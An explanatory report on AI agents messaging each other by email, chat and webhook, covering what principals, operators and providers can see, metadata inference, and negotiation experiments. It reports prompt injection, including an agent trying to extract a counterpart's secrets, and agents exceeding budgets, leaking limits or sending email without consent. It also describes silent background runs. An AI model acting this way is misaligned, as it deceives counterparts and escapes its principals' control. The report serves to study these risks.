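# AI agents that deal with each other by email, chat and webhook: what people can see and what must be recorded

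## How do AI agents come to message each other by email, chat and webhook?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps. It can search a mailbox, send a message or place an order, then use the result to decide what to do next. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Its operator is the organisation that runs it and controls its settings, accounts and logs. A firm that sets up its own purchasing agent is both principal and operator, while someone who signs up for a consumer assistant is the principal of an agent that a technology company operates.

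Agents now have accounts on messaging systems designed for people or for general software, such as email and workplace chat. They also use webhooks, which are automatic web requests that one system sends to another when something happens, without showing them to a person. These channels work the same way when agents use them, so an email from one agent to another is an ordinary email. When there are agents at both ends, they can exchange offers, data and commitments (messages or actions that bind the principal) before any person reads them.

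In an invented example, firm A needs 1,000 units of a part. Its purchasing agent and firm B's sales agent agree on the price by email and confirm it in a chat channel the two firms share. A webhook then places the order.

### The path of a message

Firm B's agent writes an offer, and the software around the model passes the text to firm B's mail server. That server looks up the server for firm A's domain and delivers the message there. Firm A's agent software either checks the mailbox at intervals or gets a notification from the mail provider when a message arrives. It then copies the sender, subject and body into the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from at that moment: the operator's instructions, a list of tools, whatever remains of earlier exchanges, and now firm B's offer.

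The model outputs a choice of action, such as a request to look up last year's price. The software runs the lookup, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model outputs a counter-offer and a request to send it. The software sends it without a person's approval unless its settings require approval.

Chat works in much the same way, often through a webhook. When firm B's agent posts its confirmation, the chat platform sends an automatic request to firm A's agent software, which puts the post, and perhaps the last few posts before it, into the model's context. The model's reply goes back to the platform and appears in the channel under the agent's name. If a channel holds many agents, one post can trigger several replies, and each reply can trigger more. Developers commonly make their bots ignore other bots for this reason. According to a New York Times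 story that The Indian Express carried in October 2026, Dorothy Chang, a New York venture investor, put 14 people's agents into one chatroom. She worried, among other things, that they might post enough to crash the site, so she limited them to 30 minutes. She also banned links.

The last message is a webhook. Firm A's agent marks the purchase as approved in firm A's purchasing system, which makes the system send a web request to an address that firm B supplied beforehand. The request carries a few labelled values, such as item number, quantity and price. Firm B's server checks that the request came from firm A, usually with a shared secret, and firm B's order system books the 1,000 units. There may be no model at the receiving end. If there is one, software copies the values into the model's context, as it would the body of an email. People can find the order afterwards in either firm's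 system, but the request doesn't pass through an inbox where someone might see it.

A delivered message may never reach the model, or may reach it and later drop out of its context. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two arrangements. Under "push", every message enters the context in order of arrival, and the oldest ones drop out once the context is full. Under "pull", messages wait in an inbox outside the context until the recipient's own rules select them. In the paper's model, an agent reads at most *b* messages per step and its context holds at most *C* tokens (words or pieces of words), so it needs one rule for what to read and another for what to keep.

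They then simulated agents that each organised several meetings at once, and measured how often an agent proposed a time that invitees had already turned down. With 20 meetings under way and a limited memory, an agent that forgot its oldest messages made this mistake in 97% of its proposals. The rate fell to 58% when the model chose which conversations to keep. With the whole history in the context, it was about 11%, but this used 10.5 times as many tokens as retrieving exactly the right conversation. At one heavy level of junk mail, agents that read messages in order of arrival missed every genuine request.

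The percentages come from simulations in which the researchers set the memory limits, so they are weak evidence of how often a real purchasing agent forgets. But a real agent can forget in the same way. Firm B's refusal can be in firm A's mailbox while firm A's agent proceeds as if it had never arrived.

The operator's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text in the same context, so the model can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is text in a message or document that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated it on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, which could treat content on a malicious web page as a command. The text can also come from another agent. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times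 report, describes a study by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. In one negotiation, an agent used prompt injection to try to get its counterpart's confidential information.

### Acting without a prompt

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists six products in which an event such as a new email or a database change can start a deployed agent, which then carries out the task with no human involvement. The products are Glean, Google Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. A person configures the trigger and the permitted actions beforehand.

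A timer can also start an agent, without any event. The Agents of Chaos study used OpenClaw, open-source agent software that people can run on their own machines. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that calls the model every 30 minutes by default, with a standing instruction to check whether anything needs attention. The model has its tools during these runs, so it can open the mailbox, find firm B's counter-offer and answer it. If nothing needs raising, the model returns a set phrase to that effect, which the software suppresses.

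This is sensible, since nobody wants 48 messages a day with no news, but it means the model can run 48 times a day while the user sees nothing. The closing answer is suppressed whatever the run did before it, so a run that sends an email and ends with the set phrase can look the same to the user as a run that did nothing. If firm A's agent has a heartbeat and firm B's agent starts on every new email, the two can complete ten rounds of negotiation in about five hours, all between midnight and breakfast.

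Makers of consumer assistants differ on how much an assistant may do without being prompted. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026, do background research unprompted, but only with read-only tools that cannot send messages, as Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports. Muse, Meta's assistant, keeps working after its user closes the app and can negotiate for them. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it asks the user before it sends an email or buys anything. Instinct, from a San Francisco startup, is less restricted. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* relays the case of a tester whose assistant sent an email on their behalf without consent.

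### Declared fields, and why email persists

Engineers have some channels made for agents. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google introduced in 2025. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas et al., 2026) describes its parts. An agent card is a machine-readable description of an agent's identifier, the kinds of work it accepts, the messages it understands and the extent of its authority. A task is a unit of work with a tracked status, such as submitted, working, completed, failed or awaiting a person's authorisation. Agents exchange messages within a task, and the finished output is called an artifact.

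Over A2A, firm A's agent would fetch firm B's card and find that firm B accepts requests for quotes. It would then open a task for 1,000 units. Both sides would have a status for that task, which could stay at "needs authorisation" until a manager approved the price. In email, the same facts would be somewhere in the text of the messages, possibly several replies down.

For Dave and colleagues, the benefit is that software between the two agents can also read the exchange. Each message declares its type and structure in labelled fields, so a router or an audit logger can tell what action it calls for without interpreting any sentences. But they are proposing a stricter version of A2A for nuclear licensing, and their claim that messages "are not free-form chat" fits that version better than the general standard, which lets a message consist of plain text. Two firms could adopt ordinary A2A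 and still send each other the same prose as before, with a task number attached.

Even with declared fields, two agents can read the same message differently. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols and found that most handle delivery and format well but offer little for clarifying or confirming what a request means. A2A, for example, can check that a message is well formed, but if firm A wants 1,000 single parts and firm B sells in boxes of ten, a quantity of "1,000" passes every check even though firm B may read it as 1,000 boxes. Two older agent languages, KQML from the 1990s and FIPA-ACL from around 2002, tried to define meaning formally. According to the survey, they were too rigid for open-ended settings because they depended on hand-built vocabularies.

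A2A also requires both sides to have installed it, while email needs only an address. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier received an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude, Anthropic's model. He published the message in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The sender said it had a rented server, a wallet with $4.75 in it and 24 hours to turn that into $10, and that it had set up its own mail server to write to him. The email is the only evidence for those details, but it reached Schneier even though he had never dealt with the sender and nobody had connected his systems to anything.

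An everyday example is Instinct, a personal assistant with its own email address, which it uses to open accounts, contact businesses and follow up, according to ENTER.CO's *Instinct por WhatsApp, así funciona el asistente personal*. A user who wants to return a purchase forwards the order confirmation, and the agent emails the shop's support desk until it gets a shipping label. If the shop uses an agent to answer its support email, the two agents end up writing to each other without the user or the shop having planned it.

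This advantage belongs mostly to email. A chat message needs a shared workspace or a phone number the platform allows, and a webhook needs an address and a format that the two sides agreed in advance. Chat and webhooks have the advantage that firms have already connected them to their business software. At Chang's chatroom party, one agent complained that agents were stuck with email, "a protocol from 1982 with a signature scheme from 2007". The dates are right, and the signature scheme lets the receiving server check which domain signed a message, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it.

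Platform owners can also block AI agents from their channels. The Indian Express' *Instinct fixes WhatsApp disruption* (2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse in October 2026, and that several Instinct users said WhatsApp had banned their accounts, which raised suspicions about Meta's restrictions on third-party agents. No single company can block agents from all email, which is another reason to expect agents to keep using it.

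### How common it is

The AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, is the closest thing to a census of AI agent products. It covers 30 widely used agents and records 45 items of information about each, drawn from public documentation and correspondence with developers, as of 31 December 2025.

| What the documentation shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Support for A2A | 6 |
| Support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data | 20 |
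| No documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| Stable technical identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Identifiers that resemble an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |

All six A2A supporters are business platforms. Far more of the products had a standard way to reach tools than had one for reaching other agents, which leaves agents to contact each other through ordinary channels such as email, chat and webhooks.

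The Index presents the figure of 21 under the statement that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, but the researchers read documentation and did not test the products. The figure counts agents with no documented disclosure, and some of them may well disclose in practice. Business platforms generally leave the duty to disclose to the customer, so firm B, not the maker of its agent, would decide whether firm A learns that a program is writing.

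The technical identifiers apply to web requests. They are a label that a program gives when it visits a website and a published range of network addresses. One product, ChatGPT Agent, also signs each request cryptographically. None of these identifiers marks an email, so a purchasing agent that signs its web visits can still send email that looks like any employee's.

The Index also predates the consumer assistants that spread in the autumn of 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* reports that Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times in little over a month and that Instinct's user numbers were growing by about 10% a day. In November, Meta added Muse to Instagram's direct messages, where it can check a user's other threads on request, according to Engadget's *Meta is bringing Muse to Instagram*. In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology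 columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), who has handed his inbox over to an AI agent, expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse.

Some of these assistants already message each other. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) reproduces posts from September by two Instinct users. One had told his assistant to ask his sister's assistant for her Netflix code. The other had her assistant contact her boyfriend's assistant to plan a surprise, then posted the text that his assistant had sent him. Together the posts drew well over a million views, but both are anecdotes from people who shared the exchanges because they found them funny.

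OpenAI has so far kept its Dots from messaging other agents. When it let users text their Dots in October, it promised that "your dot can only text you", according to Engadget's *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent* (2026). On 1 December a member of the Dots team said the company wanted Dots to communicate with one another but was not actively working on it, according to Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026). The Exame article also mentions an experimental feature of Anthropic's Claude Code, off by default, that lets agents on a team message each other directly, though they all work inside that one tool.

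Such limits do not block every route between agents. Meta states that no one else's agent can reach the machine on which a user's Muse runs, and a second agent on that machine must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. These measures protect the computer, but another agent's words can still arrive in any email that Muse reads for its user.

None of these works gives a figure for how much email agents now send each other. The Index records product features, not message traffic, Hylak offers only his two posts, and the press figures count downloads and users. Counting these emails would require determining whether each sender and recipient was an agent or a person. The large mail providers are better placed than outsiders to try this, at least for agents that connect to a mailbox through an approved app. An agent that runs its own mail server, like Schneier's correspondent, would be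 harder to find.

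## What can each party see of an exchange between two agents?

Firm A's purchasing agent has instructions to pay no more than $100 a unit, and firm B's sales agent has instructions to accept no less than $80. Neither agent knows the other's limit. After six emails they settle on $90 for 1,000 units, or $90,000 in total. Firm B's agent posts "1,000 units at $90, as agreed?" in the shared chat channel, firm A's agent replies "Confirmed", and a webhook places the order.

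In each firm, the principal and the operator are usually different people. At firm A, the principal is a purchasing manager, who is responsible for the $90,000, and the operator is an IT team, which controls the agent's accounts and logs. At firm B, the principal is a sales manager and the operator is that firm's own IT team. The table shows what each party can see under ordinary business settings.

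| Party | Email | Shared chat channel | Webhook | Agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two managers (principals) | Text, if they can open the agent's mailbox | Text, if they are in the channel | Nothing, until the order appears in their own system | Nothing, unless IT shares it |
| The two IT teams (operators) | Text | Text, if they are in the channel, can export it or save a copy | The values sent or received | At most a summary, for their own agent |
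| Mail or chat provider | Text | Text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model provider | Text that its model processes | Text that its model processes | Nothing, unless a model reads the values | All of it, for its own model |
| Network company in between | Servers, time and size only | Servers, time and size only | Servers, time and size only | Nothing |
| Regulator | Nothing until it asks, then what the firms kept | Same | Same | Same |

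Encryption only partly limits what these parties can see. Mail servers usually encrypt messages in transit, but each firm's mail provider stores a copy that it can read. Slack, the workplace chat platform, lets large customers encrypt stored messages with their own keys. In a channel that two firms share, however, firm A's keys cover only the messages from its own side, according to Slack. End-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, would prevent the mail provider from reading messages, but the model provider could still see them because the agent's software has to decrypt an email before the model can process it.

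The model provider may see more than anyone else. It receives the operator's instructions, including the price limit, and every email the agent reads. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the two firms could easily share a provider. That company would then have processed both the $100 and the $80, which nobody at either firm has seen together. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic deletes most text sent through its API (the connection other software uses to reach its models) within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. For customers approved for "zero data retention", Anthropic stores no text except as needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers.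 Processing or storing the text doesn't mean that anyone at the provider reads the two sides of the deal or connects them.

A regulator cannot see any channel live and depends on what the firms kept and can retrieve. Slack lists court orders and financial-sector archiving rules among the reasons a customer may have to export messages.

When people call a deal between two agents invisible, they may mean any of five different things.

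### Nothing was recorded

Suppose firm A's manager asks why the agent accepted $90 after offering $88. The emails contain both prices but no explanation. If the agent runs on one of Anthropic's models, its operator can never get the raw reasoning, and can get at most a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. By default, the newer models return an empty field instead of a summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the operator can store but not read. If firm A's IT team kept that default, it has no readable reasoning to show the manager. The team could ask the agent to explain itself now, but the answer would be new text written after the event.

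An agent's memory files may not preserve the full exchange. They are notes that the agent's software keeps, often on the operator's own machine, to help with the next decision. One of the memory rules that Sreedhar and colleagues compared thins out the older half of an agent's history, keeping only the latest reply from each sender. Under that rule, firm B's final offer of $90 could survive while its earlier, higher offers disappeared. Another rule keeps a "promise list", which in their simulations held the hours an agent had promised for each open meeting. Firm A's agent could keep a similar list with "1,000 units at $90" on it. The manager could learn from the list what the agent had agreed to, but not how it reached that agreement. An agent that can write to its memory files can usually overwrite them too.

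How long a trace lasts also depends on which product the operator chose. Text sent through the API lasts 30 days, but transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, last six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

### It was recorded, but nobody reads it

Firm A's manager could read the six emails in the agent's mailbox at any time, but she first hears of the deal when an invoice for $90,000 arrives.

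The agents' exchange left a much better record than a phone call between the two managers would have, but no person took part in it. The agents left the full text in two mailboxes and a chat channel. On paid plans, Slack keeps messages for as long as the workspace exists unless the customer changes the setting, although deleting a channel permanently deletes its messages. If the managers had settled on $90 by phone, the phone company would have the time and length of the call, and the price would exist only in their memories and perhaps on a notepad. But either manager might have noticed on the day that the price was high, and an auditor could question them both a year later.

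Sometimes people can't see an exchange because they don't have access to it. If the agents confirm the price in a direct message instead of a channel, the manager won't come across it. Slack says that on its cheaper plans, a workspace owner who wants to export direct messages must apply to the company and show a legal order, the members' consent or a legal right to the data. Customers on the two higher plans can apply for a tool that exports them. Salesforce, which owns Slack, says that monitoring across a whole organisation requires an enterprise plan and that the owners must ask Slack to switch it on. Firm A's IT team can more easily set the agent's software to save a copy of every message it sends or receives, but the team must do this before the negotiation starts.

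### Each side holds half

In a shared Slack channel, each firm's settings for retention, editing and deletion apply only to messages from its own side. Suppose firm A keeps everything but firm B deletes its messages after 30 days. Firm B's "1,000 units at $90, as agreed?" would then disappear from the channel, leaving firm A with only its own reply, "Confirmed". Firm B could also set Slack to keep messages but not their edit history. If its agent posted $95 and then corrected it to $90, the channel's record would contain only the second figure.

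If a firm permits it, employees can also set a shorter or longer message retention period for their own private channels and direct messages in Slack, according to Slack's *Edit message retention settings for specific conversations*.

Google Chat has a different rule for direct messages between two firms. Since 2025, the retention policy of the firm whose user starts the conversation has applied to both sides, according to Google's *Guide to Chat 1:1 DM retention changes*. The choice of firm is permanent. Both users can see who started the conversation, but Google doesn't show them the policy. If firm A keeps chats for three months and its agent writes first, firm B's staff can no longer see the conversation after three months. Firm B can keep a copy for longer if it has set up Vault, Google's archiving product, to do so. An agent can therefore determine how long people at another firm see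 a conversation by sending the first message, and probably nobody at either firm considered this when setting the agent up.

The price limits are also split between the firms, this time deliberately. Firm A's records contain the $100 limit and firm B's contain the $80 limit. An auditor would need both to judge how well either agent had bargained, and neither firm has much reason to show its limit to the other.

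### The traffic does not look like agents

Firm B's sales manager wants to know how many of her customers now buy through agents, but she can't find out from her mailbox. Firm A's agent writes ordinary prose from an ordinary address, and most products in the AI Agent Index have no documented default practice of disclosing that they are AI. She can't find out from a chat export either. According to Slack, an export includes outside participants' display names next to their messages but no list of who they are. An operator can also give an agent any display name. Firm B could therefore have a complete record of every exchange and still identify none of them as conversations between agents.

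### The origin was lost on the way

Six months later, firm B's accountant asks who at firm A approved the $90. The order system has the item number, the quantity and the price, and the shared secret shows that the request came from firm A's purchasing system. Nothing in the request identifies the agent, the emails in which it agreed the price, or the manager whose budget it spent. The emails and the chat message still exist, but no common number links them to the order. Some mail relays also remove the original sender's address, which breaks the link even earlier in the exchange.

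### What an observer can infer without reading any text

Even if every message is encrypted, the network needs an address to deliver it to. An outsider can still see the messages' metadata: which address contacts which, when, in which direction and with how much data. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) tested how much an outsider could work out from this metadata.

Dangol built a data set called A2A-METATRACE from the official sample agents for A2A, running on OpenAI and Gemini models. It contains 270 workflows, each a sequence of contacts between agents that completes one task. The workflows cover nine types of task, and Dangol built each type in three ways, with a different combination of agents each time. A classifier (a program trained to sort examples into groups) correctly identified the type from the metadata alone 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Its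 accuracy was 37% after the first three-tenths of a workflow and had reached 67% by four-tenths.

The classifier did this by recognising routines. When Dangol tested it on combinations of agents that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 18%, and for seven of the nine types it recognised no workflows. So an observer would learn little from a one-off deal. But if firm A bought parts from firm B in the same way every month, an observer who had watched several rounds might expect the next order before firm A's manager knew of it.

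Agent traffic was harder to classify than traffic between microservices, the small programs that make up a large online service. When Dangol ran the same test on both, using only the features they had in common, the classifier scored 92% on microservices and 66% on agents. Dangol sees the difference between them in who can watch, because microservice traffic mostly stays within one company, while agents at two firms reach each other through networks and hosts that neither firm controls. Dangol also checked 1,424 server addresses in a public registry for the Model Context Protocol and found that 75% were behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google. Those servers offer tools to agents, so the figure is only indirect evidence about traffic between agents. Someone watching the network may also be better at spotting an agent than the person who reads its emails. Dangol cites AgentPrint, a method that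 identified which agent a person was using from encrypted traffic, with a score of 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

An outsider who can act on the type of task benefits from knowing it. Dangol measured this benefit by letting the observer pick as many workflows as one type contains and counting how many picks were of that type. The score is κ = (precision − *p*) / (1 − *p*), where precision is the share of picks that are right and *p* is the share expected from random picking. It is 0 for random picking and 1 for a perfect set. The observer scored 0.63 after seeing whole workflows and 0.41 after seeing only the first fifth of each. With 30 workflows of each type, those scores correspond to about 20 and 14 right picks out of 30, compared with about three from random picking.

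In a separate live test, a program watched the traffic at the start of a workflow and tried to claim a scarce slot before the agent that needed it. It won nearly every high-value round. But Dangol had designed the test so that this early traffic varied with the type of workflow, which made the type easy to predict. The win rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an outsider would win against two real firms, though the test is still good evidence that such a race can happen in real time.

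The study covers A2A, so its numbers may not apply to email or chat. An outsider who watches the connection between two large mail providers sees the mail of many customers mixed together. The providers can separate it by address, but they can already read the text. The webhook in the example is closer to what Dangol measured, because it goes directly from firm A's system to an address at firm B. It is also the last step, so someone who could see only the webhook would learn of the order too late to act before it.

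Hiding the pattern completely can require sending much more data. In the data set, giving the agents fresh addresses for each workflow made no difference alone. Padding messages to a fixed size and sending them on a fixed schedule reduced the classifier's accuracy to about four times chance, and combining this with fresh addresses reduced it to chance. On a live A2A connection, the same combination left accuracy at about twice chance. To reduce it to chance there, Dangol had to add a constant stream of dummy traffic, which meant sending 16 times as much data.

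Some of this protection would also hinder an auditor. Dangol's list of desirable properties includes deniability, meaning that an exchange leaves no transcript that could prove to a third party that a particular agent took part. If firm A later denied that its agent had agreed to $90, firm B would need such a transcript.

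## What happens when agents strike deals while nobody is watching?

AI agents already negotiate real purchases. Walmart has used agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Most of the detailed evidence on how such deals turn out comes from experiments, including one in which people traded their own belongings.

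### A market with no human sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. The company recruited 69 employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic then turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent.

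The agents traded in Slack. Software picked an agent at random, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, all in ordinary prose. No agent checked with its owner before it bought or sold anything. Afterwards the employees brought in the goods and swapped them. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time in separate channels, with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants could see one channel of each kind, but they didn't know how the channels differed or which one was real. The real one was an all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

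Anthropic used the mixed markets to measure how much worse owners did with a weaker agent. In the table, the p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
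| Price received as seller, same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a gap of about $2.50 is about a fifth of a typical purchase. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The price estimates cover only completed deals. If Opus agents also found better opportunities, as Anthropic acknowledges they may have, the estimates overstate the value of better bargaining.

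The owners of the weaker agents don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Anthropic also showed everyone their results from all four markets and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. A real customer would have only one set of results, so they couldn't make this comparison.

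Still, the evidence that people lost money is stronger than the evidence that they didn't notice. Deals that look unfair in opposite directions can average out to 4 on a two-ended scale. The 17 to 11 split could also reflect a modest preference for Opus, and 28 people are too few to tell. They were also ranking whole bundles of goods, so someone could sensibly prefer a bundle with nicer things to one with better prices.

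Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for that, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. On this evidence, firm A's manager couldn't make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough.

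The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and one asked his agent not to haggle because it would be dealing with his coworkers. One company's models acted for everyone, the sums were small and nobody had much reason to cheat. Of those asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service. The experiment is good evidence that agents can run a friendly market unattended, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle a deal between two firms with $90,000 at stake.

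### Four harms, one invoice

Project Deal mostly measured one kind of harm, a worse price. There are at least three others, and firm A's manager could see only one of the four from the invoice.

| Harm | Example | What the manager can see on the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding authority | Firm A's agent accepts $105 a unit | A price above her limit |
| Bad terms within its authority | Firm A's agent reveals its $100 limit, then pays $100 | A price she had allowed |
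| Invented facts | Firm B's agent promises delivery in a week, which nobody at firm B agreed to | Nothing about the promise |
| Price coordination | Firm B's agent and a rival's agent agree not to sell below $95 | A price close to the rival's |

### Exceeding authority

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a budget by having nine models bargain with each other over 50 real products from a list that included electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and each had instructions to reject any deal outside its limit. The budgets had five levels, from 20% above the list price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest level, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the right choice was to walk away.

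Buyers' agents went over budget in 0.36% of cases with the best model, GPT-4o mini, and in 11.76% with the worst, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-R1 (1.69%), GPT-4.1 (2.18%) and o3 (2.73%) were in between. Sellers' agents sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of cases. No buyer's agent went over budget when the budget was at or above the list price.

The averages therefore depend on how many tight or impossible budgets the researchers included, and on GPT-4o's judgments of whether a buyer had accepted. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are poor predictions for an agent that firm A might buy today. But even the capable models broke an explicit spending limit now and then, and an operator with thousands of negotiations a year should expect that to happen.

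*Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in a simulated market. An agent can only propose an action. A separate platform checks the proposal against the market's rules, and only approved proposals change orders, stock or payments. Each task tests one model as a buyer or a merchant, while the agents it deals with follow fixed rules. The models' average scores on the main set of 200 tasks ranged from 65.9% to 85.6%.

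That set produced 2,000 runs, of which 861 fell short of full marks. Fan and colleagues traced 122 of those, about 6% of all runs, mainly to problems with authority, meaning that the agent proposed something the platform rejected or did something unsafe. They chose the tasks to cover a wide range of skills, not to match the mix of purchases in a real business, so the 6% doesn't measure how often a deployed agent would overstep.

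Firm A could copy part of this design by setting its purchasing system to refuse any order above $100 a unit. That would stop the webhook but not the chat message. If firm A's agent has already replied "Confirmed" to $105, firm B's staff may believe they have a deal, and whether they do is a question of contract law. In the simulated market, an agent's acceptance has no effect until the platform approves it, while email and chat deliver it to the other side at once.

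### Bad terms that nobody notices

Suppose firm B's agent asks about the budget and firm A's agent answers truthfully that it can pay up to $100 a unit. Firm B will accept $80, so a price of $90 would split the $20 difference equally. Once firm B's agent knows the limit, it can hold out for $100, raising the price by up to $10 a unit, or $10,000 on 1,000 units. Firm A's manager then gets an invoice for $100,000 at a price she had authorised. Nothing on it looks odd, and only the record of the negotiation would show that her agent revealed the limit.

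A leak like this doesn't make the deal fail or reduce its total value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents playing a buyer and a supplier agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest joint gain available, leaving aside the cost of delay. The agents did well at finding deals, but a joint-gain score can't show whether one side gave its limit away. In the running example, the joint gain is $20,000 whether the price is $90 or $100.

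Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller's agent asked. The seller's agent then made offers close to the buyer's budget. Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, even though that price was in their instructions. This happened mostly when budgets were generous, and the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini avoided it.

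An agent that reveals its spending limit doesn't always pay more. In Project Deal, one employee's agent told the whole channel it had up to $100 for a bike. The seller's agent still asked for $75 and settled for $65. Everyone had started with $100, so the limit was hardly a secret. In Agentic Commerce World, a merchant agent's reply repeated the buyer's exact private budget, and a privacy check on the platform blocked the reply. Ordinary email has no such check unless an operator adds one.

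A high price limit may cost the buyer money even if it stays secret. In Zhu and colleagues' study, buyers' agents tended to accept the first price that fell within a generous budget, and they got bigger discounts when money was tight. The gap between the best and worst average discount was nearly 9% of the list price. Some of that gap comes from the study's design, because a buyer with a budget below the list price can only stay within it by getting a discount. Firm A's manager might still be wise to give the agent a limit of $92 and require her own approval for anything higher. If the agent then leaked its limit, firm A would lose at most $2,000 compared with paying $90.

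An agent can also lose money by answering too soon. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by agents. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or contractors, asked about prices and features, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

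where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and *P* is the price. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants $20 worth of food therefore gains $20 by paying that price to the right restaurant, and loses $20 by paying it to one that lacks, say, the parking they asked for.

When the search supplied only the best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. Their agents were much worse at waiting for other proposals. Across the models, agents took the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though for GPT-4.1 in one test it was about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%).

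Accepting the first offer loses money only if a better one would have come later. Suppose firm A's agent writes to three suppliers for 1,000 units, and firm B's agent replies within seconds, offering $90 a unit. If a rival offers $85 an hour later, firm A's agent may already have confirmed the order and overpaid by $5,000. Firm A's manager probably wouldn't hear about the lower offer. Firm A could forbid its agent to accept anything before a deadline, which would be a simple fix if the agent obeyed.

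When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents spoke to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer from one of them. The businesses were invented and the agents never learned from past purchases, so a real purchasing agent with a record of past suppliers might do better.

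An agent can get a decent price and still buy the wrong thing. In one Agentic Commerce World task, the buyer's agent had to spend at most $140, get at least a year's warranty, and prioritize quality among the products that met both conditions. Two products qualified. One cost $91 and had a quality score of 82, and the other cost $108 and scored 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one. The platform approved the order because it broke no limit, and the payment went through. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

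Fan and colleagues checked how many such mistakes would be invisible to someone who looked only at the result. Of the 861 imperfect runs, 99 (11.5%) ended with the same orders, stock and payments as a flawless run of the same task. Someone who saw the agent's full sequence of public actions still couldn't have told 45 of the runs (5.2%) from a flawless one. These percentages count only the runs that were impossible to distinguish from a flawless run, so human reviewers might well miss more.

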